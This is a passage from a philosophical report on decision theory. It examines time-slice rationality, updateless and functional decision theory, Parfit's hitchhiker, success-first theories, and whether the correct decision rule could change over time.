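This removes a premise from several earlier arguments. Strotz and Hammond both assumed that people judge their options from the present and that they should not reverse their plans. A time-slice theorist accepts the first assumption but sees no reason to accept the second. Without it, exponential discounting and expected utility can't be defended on the grounds that a person's preferences at different moments must agree, though there may be other arguments for them. Similarly, a decision theory doesn't have to be invariant just because its followers would otherwise undo their own plans. Any argument for invariance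 has to rest on what makes a single choice rational.

Hedden's two claims do not commit time-slice theorists to rejecting updateless choice. Meacham describes a rule that satisfies Synchronicity because it uses only the agent's current beliefs and values. The agent estimates from its present beliefs what its initial probabilities were, then follows the policy that those probabilities favour. The rule violates Impartiality if the agent gives special weight to its own starting beliefs, but not if it uses a prior that is rational for everyone, as Hedden's is. Hedden and an updateless theorist could therefore share a prior P, though only Hedden conditions it on all the agent's present evidence. Ruling out updateless choice requires the further claim that an agent should evaluate its options by what it now knows.

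### Parfit's hitchhiker

The disagreement is easiest to see in Parfit's hitchhiker. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert with no money on them. A driver who is very good at predicting people will take them to the city, but only if the driver predicts that they will pay $1,000 on arrival. Nobody can enforce the payment. The hitchhiker values survival at $1,000,000 and otherwise cares only about money, not about gratitude or keeping promises.

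Suppose the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time. The table gives the value of each choice as judged from the desert before the prediction and from the city.

| Standpoint | Pay in the city | Refuse in the city |
|---|---|---|
| In the desert | 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010 | 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 |
| In the city | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |

Judged from the desert, being someone who will pay is better by $979,010, and it would still be better if the driver predicted correctly only 51% of the time. Judged from the city, paying only costs $1,000. CDT and EDT both recommend refusing there, because the hitchhiker is already safe and paying would neither cause the rescue nor be further evidence of it. An updateless agent pays, because it chooses the policy that looked best before it knew that the driver had stopped.

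A time-slice theorist who evaluates options by present knowledge accepts both rows of the table. The hitchhiker should do almost anything in the desert to make sure they will pay, but once in the city they should keep the money unless something they did in the desert now prevents it.

DiGiovanni, who defends this position in an online essay, quotes a challenge from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith says that in the desert he would gladly rig up a bomb to blow off his arm if he failed to pay. He then asks why, if he would go to such trouble to make himself pay, he shouldn't skip the bomb and "just, you know, pay in the city".

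DiGiovanni answers that the person in the desert and the person in the city are different decision-makers, even though they share values. He imagines that the hitchhiker's mother, who cares about the hitchhiker's life as much as the hitchhiker does, meets the hitchhiker and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. Nobody would ask why she doesn't just burn it, because her child is already safe and burning money cannot make the child any safer.

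The comparison shows what the view implies but gives little independent reason to accept it. In the original case, the driver stopped after predicting what the hitchhiker would do. If the driver had instead predicted what the mother would do, people who think the hitchhiker should pay would say that she should too. If the driver made no prediction about the mother, her situation lacks the feature that made paying attractive.

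### Intending and binding

DiGiovanni's better argument is about what the earlier self can achieve. The hitchhiker in the desert can intend to pay, but that intention alone neither makes the later self pay nor obliges it to, just as endorsing a social norm does not oblige other people to follow it. If the earlier self can bind the later one, it should, and then nobody needs an updateless theory to explain the payment. The bomb, for example, works by changing which act is best for the person in the city.

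People often seem to bind themselves by forming an intention. For example, someone decides in the morning to go to the gym in the evening, and goes. DiGiovanni offers two explanations for most such cases. Either the person learns nothing relevant in between, so the later self would make the same choice anyway, or the intention already settles what they will do, so there is nothing left to decide. When the later self is tempted to back out, other motives often help them follow through. By evening the person may not want to waste the effort of having planned to exercise, and someone who promised to keep a secret may feel guilty about revealing it. A hitchhiker who cares only about survival and money has no such motive to pay after reaching the city.

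A defender of paying can say that the hitchhiker is choosing a policy, and that paying is the one that leaves them best off. DiGiovanni replies that it is best only according to beliefs that leave open whether the driver will stop. The person in the city no longer has those beliefs, so the defence assumes that they should choose as if they did. Meacham makes the opposite complaint about people who ask why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial beliefs instead of its current ones. He suspects that by "reasonable" they mean what standard decision theory recommends, which is the point in dispute. Both complaints are fair, because judging the choice by either set of beliefs assumes an answer to the question of which set should guide it.

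DiGiovanni grants that a person in the desert might do well to convince themselves that updateless choice is rational. But this reason requires an earlier self who gains from the belief, and some uses of updatelessness have no such person. Philosophers have used it to settle what people should infer from the fact that they exist, but DiGiovanni points out that no earlier self "floated around in a void" before knowing whether they would exist. Some updateless theories also require an agent to set aside facts of logic, and there too no earlier self gains. He also worries that people overrate their own intentions. Someone who could still have decided otherwise may make the sacrifice a commitment requires without ever having had its benefit.

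These cases weaken the most natural argument for theories like Wei Dai's, but they do not refute the theories themselves, which never required an earlier self. Carlsmith's bomb is persuasive because a real person in the desert would want it. An imaginary agent with no evidence wants nothing on anyone's behalf, so a theory that relies on that agent's point of view needs another reason to treat it as authoritative.

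But an agent can decide moment by moment without following CDT. A reader of DiGiovanni's essay sketched a version of functional decision theory for single moments. An agent following it would take one box in Newcomb's original problem, because its choice and the forecast come from the same computation and it has not yet seen the result. It would take both boxes if they were transparent, and would refuse to pay Omega after hearing "tails".

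### Why past choices seem to bind us

Most people feel that some sequences of choices are foolish, even if no rule of rationality links one moment to another. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, tries to explain this feeling without assuming that such rules exist. He suggests that people have a standing desire to be able to tell flattering but plausible stories about their lives. People live among others who judge whether they would make good partners, and they come to care about these stories for their own sake.

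Doody supports this with two imaginary game shows. In the first, box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put a $50 voucher in box B. Then you have a change of heart and take box A, leaving the voucher behind. You would have done better to put the voucher in box A, and your behaviour looks irrational, although each choice was reasonable when you made it. (The first was reasonable if you thought your preference at least as likely to last as to change.)

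In the second show, a die roll has determined which box holds a dude ranch holiday and which holds a cruise. You prefer the ranch, which has a five in six chance of being in box B, so you put the voucher there. You then learn that the ranch is in box A, and you take box A without the voucher. Again you would have done better to put the voucher in the other box, box A, but this time you just seem unlucky.

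According to Doody, the two shows differ because you could have hidden your misfortune only in the first. If you had taken the beach holiday and the voucher there, anyone watching would have thought you knew your own mind. In the second show, the audience knows you lost a gamble whichever box you take. If you care about how your story looks, taking box A in the first show serves your present aims badly, so a theory that judges only the present moment can criticize that choice.

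This explains why an ordinary hitchhiker might pay. They would rather not be someone who cheated the driver who saved them, and they still have that preference in the city. The hitchhiker in the example has no such preference, so this gives them no reason to pay. Doody thinks we should not fully trust our intuitions about agents stipulated to care only about money. That advice also applies to people who are sure that such a hitchhiker should refuse to pay.

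### Judging a theory by how its users do

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) defends a very different approach, on which the best decision theory is the one whose users do best. He finds earlier versions in the work of Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham. False beliefs, weakness and bad luck can keep people from getting what they want, but Greene finds it odd to say that rationality can too.

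Greene compares a decision theorist to a scientist testing medicines, who varies the treatment, holds everything else fixed and sees what happens to the disease. One can run a similar thought experiment on Newcomb's problem, varying either the act or the theory that people use. If one varies the act and holds the forecast fixed, two-boxers do better. If one varies the theory and lets the predictor respond, those whose theory recommends one box do better. Greene thinks this choice of what to vary, rather than the choice between causal and evidential reasoning, divides one-boxers from two-boxers.

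Greene's test is fair only if the agents' beliefs match the real chances, they have unlimited time to think, and no one rewards or punishes them for the theory itself. Its results sometimes differ from those of EDT. In one familiar case, a medical condition causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Many philosophers think that smoking is irrational under EDT because it is evidence of the condition. Neither the act nor the agent's theory affects who has the condition, so smoking is the better choice under Greene's test for anyone who enjoys it.

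In the hitchhiker case, people whose theory requires paying average $989,010, and those whose theory requires refusing average $10,000, so Greene's test favours paying. DiGiovanni would answer that time-slice rationality is itself an account of what it means to do well. The person in the city cannot gain by paying, and the average counts people in the desert whose fate this person can no longer affect.

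Greene's approach has its own difficulty with predictions made before the agent was born. His experiment begins when an agent can first adopt a decision theory, so no theory the agent adopts can influence such a prediction. Greene says an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent and would not tell us how the agent should decide. CDT's successor likewise depended on whether a scan came before or after the agent could change itself.

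The earlier success-first theories run into similar trouble, as Greene explains.

| Theory | When the agent judges its plans | Greene's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier's | At some earlier time | The theory does not specify the time, and after the forecast the best plan is to take both boxes |
| McClennen's | When it makes a resolution | An agent that first hears of the problem after the forecast has made no resolution |
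| Meacham's, in its causal form | From its initial beliefs | The verdict depends on how likely the agent initially thought it was to be living before the forecast |

Greene illustrates the last objection with a forecast made at noon on 1 July 2017. Let p be the initial probability that the agent is living before that moment. If it is, a policy of taking one box gains $999,000 with a near-perfect predictor. If it is not, the policy loses $1,000. The policy is worth adopting only if

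p × $999,000 > (1 − p) × $1,000,

which means that p must be above 0.001. It is hard to say what probability someone with no evidence at all should give to living before July 2017. Greene thinks that functional decision theory might avoid the problem, because it does not ask whether a choice comes before or after the forecast.

Defenders of success-first theories can reply that the standard view also favours a time. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, objects that standard decision theory privileges the present, when the decision is made. Time-slice theorists accept this, but they privilege each moment equally when it is present, so no calendar date has a special role. This puts them in a better position than Gauthier, McClennen or Meacham on the third claim about time invariance in the first section. Their preference for the present is centred, in Podgorski's terms, like a preference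 for having good things soon. Anyone who thinks such preferences irrational may wonder why the present should have a special role in choice if it has none in preferences about when to have pleasures.

### Rational acts and useful procedures

Perhaps the two sides are answering different questions. In an online discussion in 2019, Ben Garfinkel distinguished a criterion, which determines whether a decision is rational, from a procedure, which an agent follows or an engineer builds into a machine. Someone can accept CDT as a criterion and still refuse to build an AI system that always follows it, because building a machine that pays drivers may have better effects. Garfinkel was sympathetic to CDT but did not want to build AI systems that always follow it, and he knew of no other supporters of CDT who did.

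MacAskill made a similar criticism of functional decision theory. He thought its defenders were mostly looking for the best procedure, whereas CDT and EDT assess acts directly, so it was odd to present the theories as rivals. The July 2026 post that treats updateless choice as a promise similarly separates assessing procedures from assessing acts.

Rob Bensinger, who took part in the 2019 discussion, rejected the division. He argued that a good decision is good for the same reasons whether a brain or a machine makes it, just as people and calculators follow the same rules of arithmetic. He thought writers such as Dai really disagree with causal decision theorists about what people should do. If people could be copied, those who accepted CDT would defect against their own copies, while those who accepted an updateless theory would cooperate.

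The distinction explains how both rows of the hitchhiker table can be correct. Having a procedure that pays is worth $979,010 in the desert, and refusing is worth $1,000 in the city. A causal decision theorist can accept both facts. But Garfinkel also formulated a criterion that success-first theorists might accept, on which an act is rational only if the procedure that would do best over the agent's lifetime would choose it. This criterion applies to acts and implies that paying in the city is rational, so it still conflicts with CDT about what someone in the city should do if they are free to choose.

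Garfinkel doubted that the choice of criterion would make much practical difference, because both criteria seem to recommend building machines that take one box even when both boxes are transparent. They do if the predictor will examine the machine after the engineer builds it. If the prediction depends on an earlier scan, CDT recommends building a two-boxer, as it did for the agent that rewrote itself at 7am, but a criterion that looks at the procedure's whole lifetime may not.

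## Whether the correct rule could differ from one date to another, 2017 to 2026

Causal, evidential and updateless theorists each take their own decision theory to be correct at all times. Another possibility is that one theory is correct today and a different one tomorrow. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, come close to this idea when they note that a person could outdo both CDT and EDT by following CDT on some days and EDT on others. They think this counts against both theories, but they don't recommend switching. They offer functional decision theory as a single rule that does as well as the person who switches.

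### What switching gains

Their example pairs Newcomb's problem with a version of the smoking case from the previous section. In this version, a lesion in an artery causes both the taste for smoking and a fatal cancer. The cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Followers of CDT smoke, and followers of EDT refrain.

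Suppose half of all agents have the lesion, whichever theory they follow. Any agent's chance of cancer is then 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 50%, so refraining is worth $500,000 on average and smoking $501,000. The table adds these to the averages for Newcomb's problem.

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| CDT: $11,000 | CDT: $501,000 | $512,000 |
| EDT: $990,000 | EDT: $500,000 | $1,490,000 |
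| EDT: $990,000 | CDT: $501,000 | $1,491,000 |
| CDT: $11,000 | EDT: $500,000 | $511,000 |

The best agent uses EDT for the boxes and CDT for smoking, but its advantage doesn't come from the dates. Suppose an agent follows EDT on Mondays and CDT on Tuesdays, and meets the two problems in random order. It averages $1,491,000 if the boxes come on Monday and $511,000 if they come on Tuesday, or $1,001,000 overall. It would average the same by tossing a coin once to choose a theory for both days, and $489,000 more by always following EDT. Switching theories helps only if the agent matches the theory to the problem, and a rule for doing that need not mention days.

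Functional decision theory is meant to be such a rule. Its followers take one box in Newcomb's problem but smoke in the smoking lesion problem, because the predictor contains a model of how they decide and the lesion does not.

Some versions of EDT also permit smoking, though Yudkowsky and Soares note that those versions recommend taking both boxes. Meacham describes a case from Arntzenius in which EDT does badly without any lesion. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. An agent told it will win would rather win $2 than $1, and an agent told it will lose would rather lose $1 than $2, so a follower of EDT always bets on the Red Sox. Over the series, it loses $7 on average,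 while a follower of CDT ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and gains $7 on average.

So an agent would do better by switching theories in several cases, but it is less clear that this discredits the theories. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. Schwarz concludes that the theory recommends having children, and that its followers in this family have much worse lives than followers of CDT would. If that is right, a person who followed functional decision theory in Newcomb's problem and CDT when deciding about children could do better than someone who always followed functional decision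 theory. The argument that Yudkowsky and Soares use against CDT and EDT would then count against their own theory.

### One rule or two

A defender of switching can always write the switch into the theory. Let A and B be rules that take an agent's beliefs b, values v and options o, and return a choice. Now define a rule that also takes the time t:

R(b, v, o, t) = A(b, v, o) if t is before noon, and B(b, v, o) otherwise.

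Anyone who thinks that theory A is correct in the morning and theory B in the afternoon can say instead that a single rule R, which follows A in the morning and B in the afternoon, is always correct. The claim that the correct theory never changes therefore rules out nothing unless one limits what a rule may take as input.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that a follower of their theory expects her decision function to give the same output for the same input today and tomorrow, just as she expects the sum of 6288 and 1048 to stay the same from week to week. But every mathematical function has this property, including R, which can still select different acts in the morning and the afternoon if the time is part of its input.

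Philosophers of science face the same problem with laws of nature. In *Could the Laws of Nature Change?*, Lange (2008) considers a force between electrons that has one strength until the universe is 10⁻¹⁰ seconds old and another strength afterwards. This could be described as one eternal law that mentions the universe's age, or as two temporary laws, each in force for its own period. Lange points out that if these descriptions do not differ, it is trivial that the laws never change. He argues that they differ because laws also govern what would have happened in circumstances that never arose. He also argues that temporary laws are impossible.

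A difference that matters is harder to find for decision rules. The rule from the first section goes by average payoffs through 2029 and by worst outcomes from 2030. Suppose that in December 2029 someone asks whether they ought to choose $100 for certain or a coin flip for $300 in January. If one dated rule holds at all times, they ought to take the $100. If the average-payoff rule is correct now and another will replace it, then by the theory that is correct in December they ought to flip the coin. But the person should make the same choices under both descriptions whenever they actually have a choice to make. For example, under both they should pay $40 in December to commit to the flip, because its average payoff of $150, minus the $40, is more than $100.

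Lange also notes that the universe's age might be a proxy for another factor. If the force changes because the universe cools below a critical temperature, a statement that mentions only the age is true by accident. Similarly, if Newcomb's problem always came on a Monday, "follow EDT on Mondays" would be good advice for anyone who wants the million, but only because the problem comes on that day.

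### Limits on what a rule may use

In a footnote, Meacham proposes a limit to keep odd rules out of his discussion: he would consider only rules whose verdicts depend on the agent's current degrees of belief, utilities and options. His example of an odd rule is to maximize expected utility if you can bind yourself and minimize it if you can't. Apart from this limit and Lange's parallel, this report's treatment of the rewriting problem is original.

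Meacham's limit excludes R, because the time is not one of the permitted inputs. But it permits "Follow A if you are confident that it is before noon, and otherwise B", because that rule depends only on beliefs, and agents usually have beliefs about the time. The limit also excludes theories that people seriously defend. Machina's agent takes account of risks that are over, and an updateless agent uses its prior, but neither agent's current degrees of belief need contain that information.

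Another option is to ban dates from the statement of the rule. According to a passage on Quotewise, Rawls held that it must be possible to state principles without proper names or "rigged definite descriptions". "Noon on 1 January 2030" works like the proper name of a moment, and "the moment at which a certain clock stops" could be a rigged description of it. But someone would still have to judge which descriptions are rigged, and CDT's successor, with its arbitrary cut-off at 7am, would be a difficult case.

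A more exact test is to move every date in the agent's situation by the same amount, including its beliefs about what time it is. An acceptable rule should give the same verdict, with any dates in the verdict moved too. The rule that switches in 2030 fails, because moving a choice from 20 December 2029 to 20 January 2030 changes the verdict from the coin flip to the $100. Rewriting the rule in terms of the agent's beliefs about the date doesn't help, because the test moves those beliefs as well. "Do what best serves your values" passes even for Garfield, because moving everything one day later makes him hate Tuesday pains instead, and he then avoids those.

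CDT also passes, because the test moves the present, the scan and the choice together. CDT's successor passes if the test also moves the moment of rewriting, and an updateless theory passes if the test moves the dates in the agent's prior. So the test excludes only rules that contain specific dates. It does not settle whether a rule may take account of the agent's history, which many of these theories disagree on.

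The main reason to accept the test is that a date alone seems unable to explain a difference in what people ought to do. Lange discusses a similar argument by the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who held that laws of nature could change only for a reason, which would involve deeper, unchanging laws. Lange replies that the most basic laws have no explanation, so a change in them might have none either. He adds that a law can govern its own replacement. For example, Article Five of the US Constitution sets out how to amend the Constitution, and people could use it to amend Article Five itself.

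CDT approves when an agent follows it until 7am and then rewrites itself, much as the Constitution allows its own amendment. But amending the Constitution makes the new text law, whereas adopting a decision rule doesn't make the rule correct.

In *Can Moral Principles Change?*, the philosopher Joseph Raz answers an argument like Poincaré's, but about what people ought to do. According to this argument, one can explain what people ought to do only by appeal to basic principles that already exist, so basic principles cannot change. Raz accepts that basic principles need to be intelligible, but holds that one can explain a principle by analogy instead of deriving it from a deeper one. By contrast, McGinn argues in *Does Ethics Have a History?* that ethical truth has no more history than the law of noncontradiction, although people's thinking about ethics has one.

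Raz's reply leaves room for basic principles to change, but it gives little support to the view that a date alone can matter. An analogy depends on how two cases are alike or unlike, and two situations that differ only in their dates are as alike as situations at different times can be. Also, if the correct rule switched at noon for no reason, a person deliberating at 12:01 would have no way to find out. These considerations make the test reasonable but do not prove it.

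### Standards that vary with the situation

Some philosophers think the standard for a rational decision can vary, as well as the verdict. Afroogh (2021), in *A Contextualist Decision Theory*, uses "invariantism" for the view that a rational agent should follow the same principle everywhere and all the time. He argues instead that the standard rises with the stakes and depends on what the agent can do.

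A local shopkeeper can rationally rely on one marketing adviser, but the owners of Google would need a committee of experts. Someone can buy a cheap lottery ticket on a hunch, but should not choose heart surgery for their daughter that way. Even an ideal reasoner need not consider every possible state of the world before buying an orange.

Afroogh first considers a more radical example, two lotteries with even odds. One wins 20 units of value or loses 10, averaging a gain of 5. The other wins 20 million or loses 10 million, averaging a gain of 5 million. Many people would think it rational to choose only the smaller lottery. But Afroogh withdraws the example because the units might not account for the risk and the regret. He concludes that a rational choice could never have less expected utility than an alternative, if "expected utility" is meant in its everyday sense, not as a particular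 formula.

This concession brings him close to the view he opposes. He uses the general idea of maximizing expected utility to explain why different agents should use different methods. Suppose a committee costs $1 million and raises profits by 1%. A shop that makes $50,000 a year would gain $500, while a company that makes $50 billion would gain $500 million. Under the same rule, the company should hire the committee and the shopkeeper should not. The date matters only if it affects the stakes or the agent's abilities, so Afroogh's view passes the test of moving every date. His argument works better against the view that everyone must always use the same formal method.

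### Agents with no wish to be steady

Johanna Thoma's dissertation, *Advice for the Steady* (2017), makes a different case for variation. Thoma asks whether an agent who takes the best means to its ends must also obey the usual requirements of decision theory, such as not having circular preferences. She argues that the requirements bind only agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable, both over time and when the other options change.

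In one of Thoma's examples, a person can turn up a painful device in a thousand steps and gets money for each step. No single step makes a noticeable difference to the pain, so the person prefers each setting to the one below it. But they also prefer the lowest setting to the highest. Suppose they must settle on a ranking without a circle, and they choose 300 as the last setting at which it is acceptable to stop. The next day they have forgotten their answer and face the same question. They want money and comfort just as much as before, but would probably choose a different setting. Thoma thinks this is permissible, because their desires are too vague to fix a single ranking.

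Someone whose rankings change over time can lose money even if none of those rankings is cyclic. Thoma imagines three apartments. B has more space and a better view than A, C has more space and a shorter commute than B, and A has a better view and a shorter commute than C. A renter who ranks C first and A last moves from A to B, and then to C. If the renter then comes to rank A first, they will pay a $25 fee to move back, which leaves them where they started with $25 less.

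The usual advice is to settle on one ranking and keep to it. Thoma points out that the renter could also avoid the loss by refusing only the final move and remaining as changeable as before. Only a renter who wants to be steady has a reason to prefer the usual advice. She makes a similar argument about the independence axiom, since an agent like the cautious one in the Allais tree can avoid a sure loss by adjusting its choices only when necessary.

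The argument depends on measuring success by an agent's basic desires, such as desires for money and comfort. Most decision theorists measure it by the agent's preferences over whole outcomes. On their view, the person who gives a different answer on the second day has different preferences, so even an invariant rule can give a different verdict. On Thoma's view, the person's desires are the same and the theory permits both answers on both days. An invariant rule must therefore permit the same options each time, but the agent need not pick the same one.

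Someone might also not want stability until the age of forty. The requirements would then begin to bind them, but the principle that these requirements bind anyone who wants stability would have been true all along. Thoma's argument is a greater threat to time consistency, because it makes a requirement that many theorists regard as universal depend on a desire that some people lack.

### Uncertainty about the theory

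An agent can also act differently from day to day because it is unsure which decision theory is correct. *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (MacAskill 2016) explores the idea that decision theory should account for this uncertainty. One way is to score an option under each theory, multiply each score by the agent's confidence in that theory, and add up the results.

In Newcomb's problem, let T be the amount in the transparent box, let e be the agent's confidence in EDT, and let its remaining confidence go to CDT. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is better by $980,000 − T according to EDT, and two-boxing is better by T according to CDT. The agent takes one box if

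e × ($980,000 − T) > (1 − e) × T,

which simplifies to e × $980,000 > T. An agent with 10% confidence in EDT therefore takes one box whenever the transparent box contains less than $98,000. It takes one box if that box contains the usual $1,000, but both if it contains $200,000. If a good argument for CDT then lowers its confidence in EDT to 0.1%, it takes both boxes even for $1,000. An observer might think that the agent had changed theories twice, but it used the same formula each time.

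The sum makes sense only if the theories share a scale. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that they do, because CDT and EDT differ only about which probabilities to use, and an agent can value outcomes the same way under both. The paper also reports a study in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake according to EDT.

Their best example involves doses of a cure for a fatal disease. The transparent box contains one dose, and the opaque box contains ten if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. For $5, the agent can buy a book from the distant future that proves which decision theory is correct. The agent should save the $5 and take both boxes according to CDT, or save it and take only the opaque box according to EDT. Yet with so many lives at stake, it seems reckless for an agent who is unsure which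 theory is correct not to buy the book. This suggests that, in some sense, people ought to take account of their uncertainty about decision theory.

But the agent may also be unsure how to weigh the theories. It could use a causal or an evidential version of the higher-level rule, or follow whichever theory it finds most likely. It would need a third-level rule to choose among these, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume that it has a solution. If there is no solution, an uncertain agent may have no rule at any level that it can be sure of. Even so, one rule could be correct throughout. As Lange remarks about physics, people's beliefs about the laws can change without the laws changing.

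MacAskill and colleagues also mention Nozick's 1993 proposal that CDT and EDT both have real authority and that the weights measure how much each has. The weights would then be part of the correct theory, and would not change just because the agent read a persuasive book.

### Better reasoning or a new theory

Real agents have limited time and computing power, and their methods improve. Suppose an agent tries to maximize its average payoff, but can estimate the average only by simulating random outcomes. It considers a gamble with a 99% chance of winning $50 and a 1% chance of losing $10,000, which is worth −$50.50 on average. On Monday the agent simulates ten outcomes. There is about a 90% chance that none is a loss, in which case it estimates the gamble's value at $50 and accepts. By Friday it can simulate 10,000 outcomes, about 100 of which will be losses, and it almost certainly declines.

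The agent has improved its approximation of the same rule. If someone had shown it the longer calculation on Monday, it would have accepted the result as a correction of its estimate. An agent that switches from judging by averages to judging by worst outcomes has adopted a new rule, because further averaging would never have led it there. A CDT agent that rewrites itself at 7am has also adopted a new rule. It approves of the change because its successor will earn more, and it has found no error in its earlier calculations.

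Choosing a method is also a decision, as Skyrms says in a passage Meacham quotes. If each simulated outcome costs one cent, simulating 10,000 of them costs $100. The ten-outcome method costs ten cents and loses about $46 on average by accepting the gamble too often. So under the same rule, the cruder method can be better on Monday and the more careful one can be better once computing is cheaper. The agent cannot know exactly how much calculation is worthwhile without doing the calculation it is trying to avoid, so it has to guess.

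Some agents begin with a rule too vague for anyone to tell which theory it approximates. Suppose someone has always tried to "do what works out best", without asking whether that means the act that causes the best results or the act that is correlated with them. They then study Newcomb's problem and decide to take one box. Their old rule was compatible with both CDT and EDT, so there may be no fact about whether they have changed their theory or worked out what it was.
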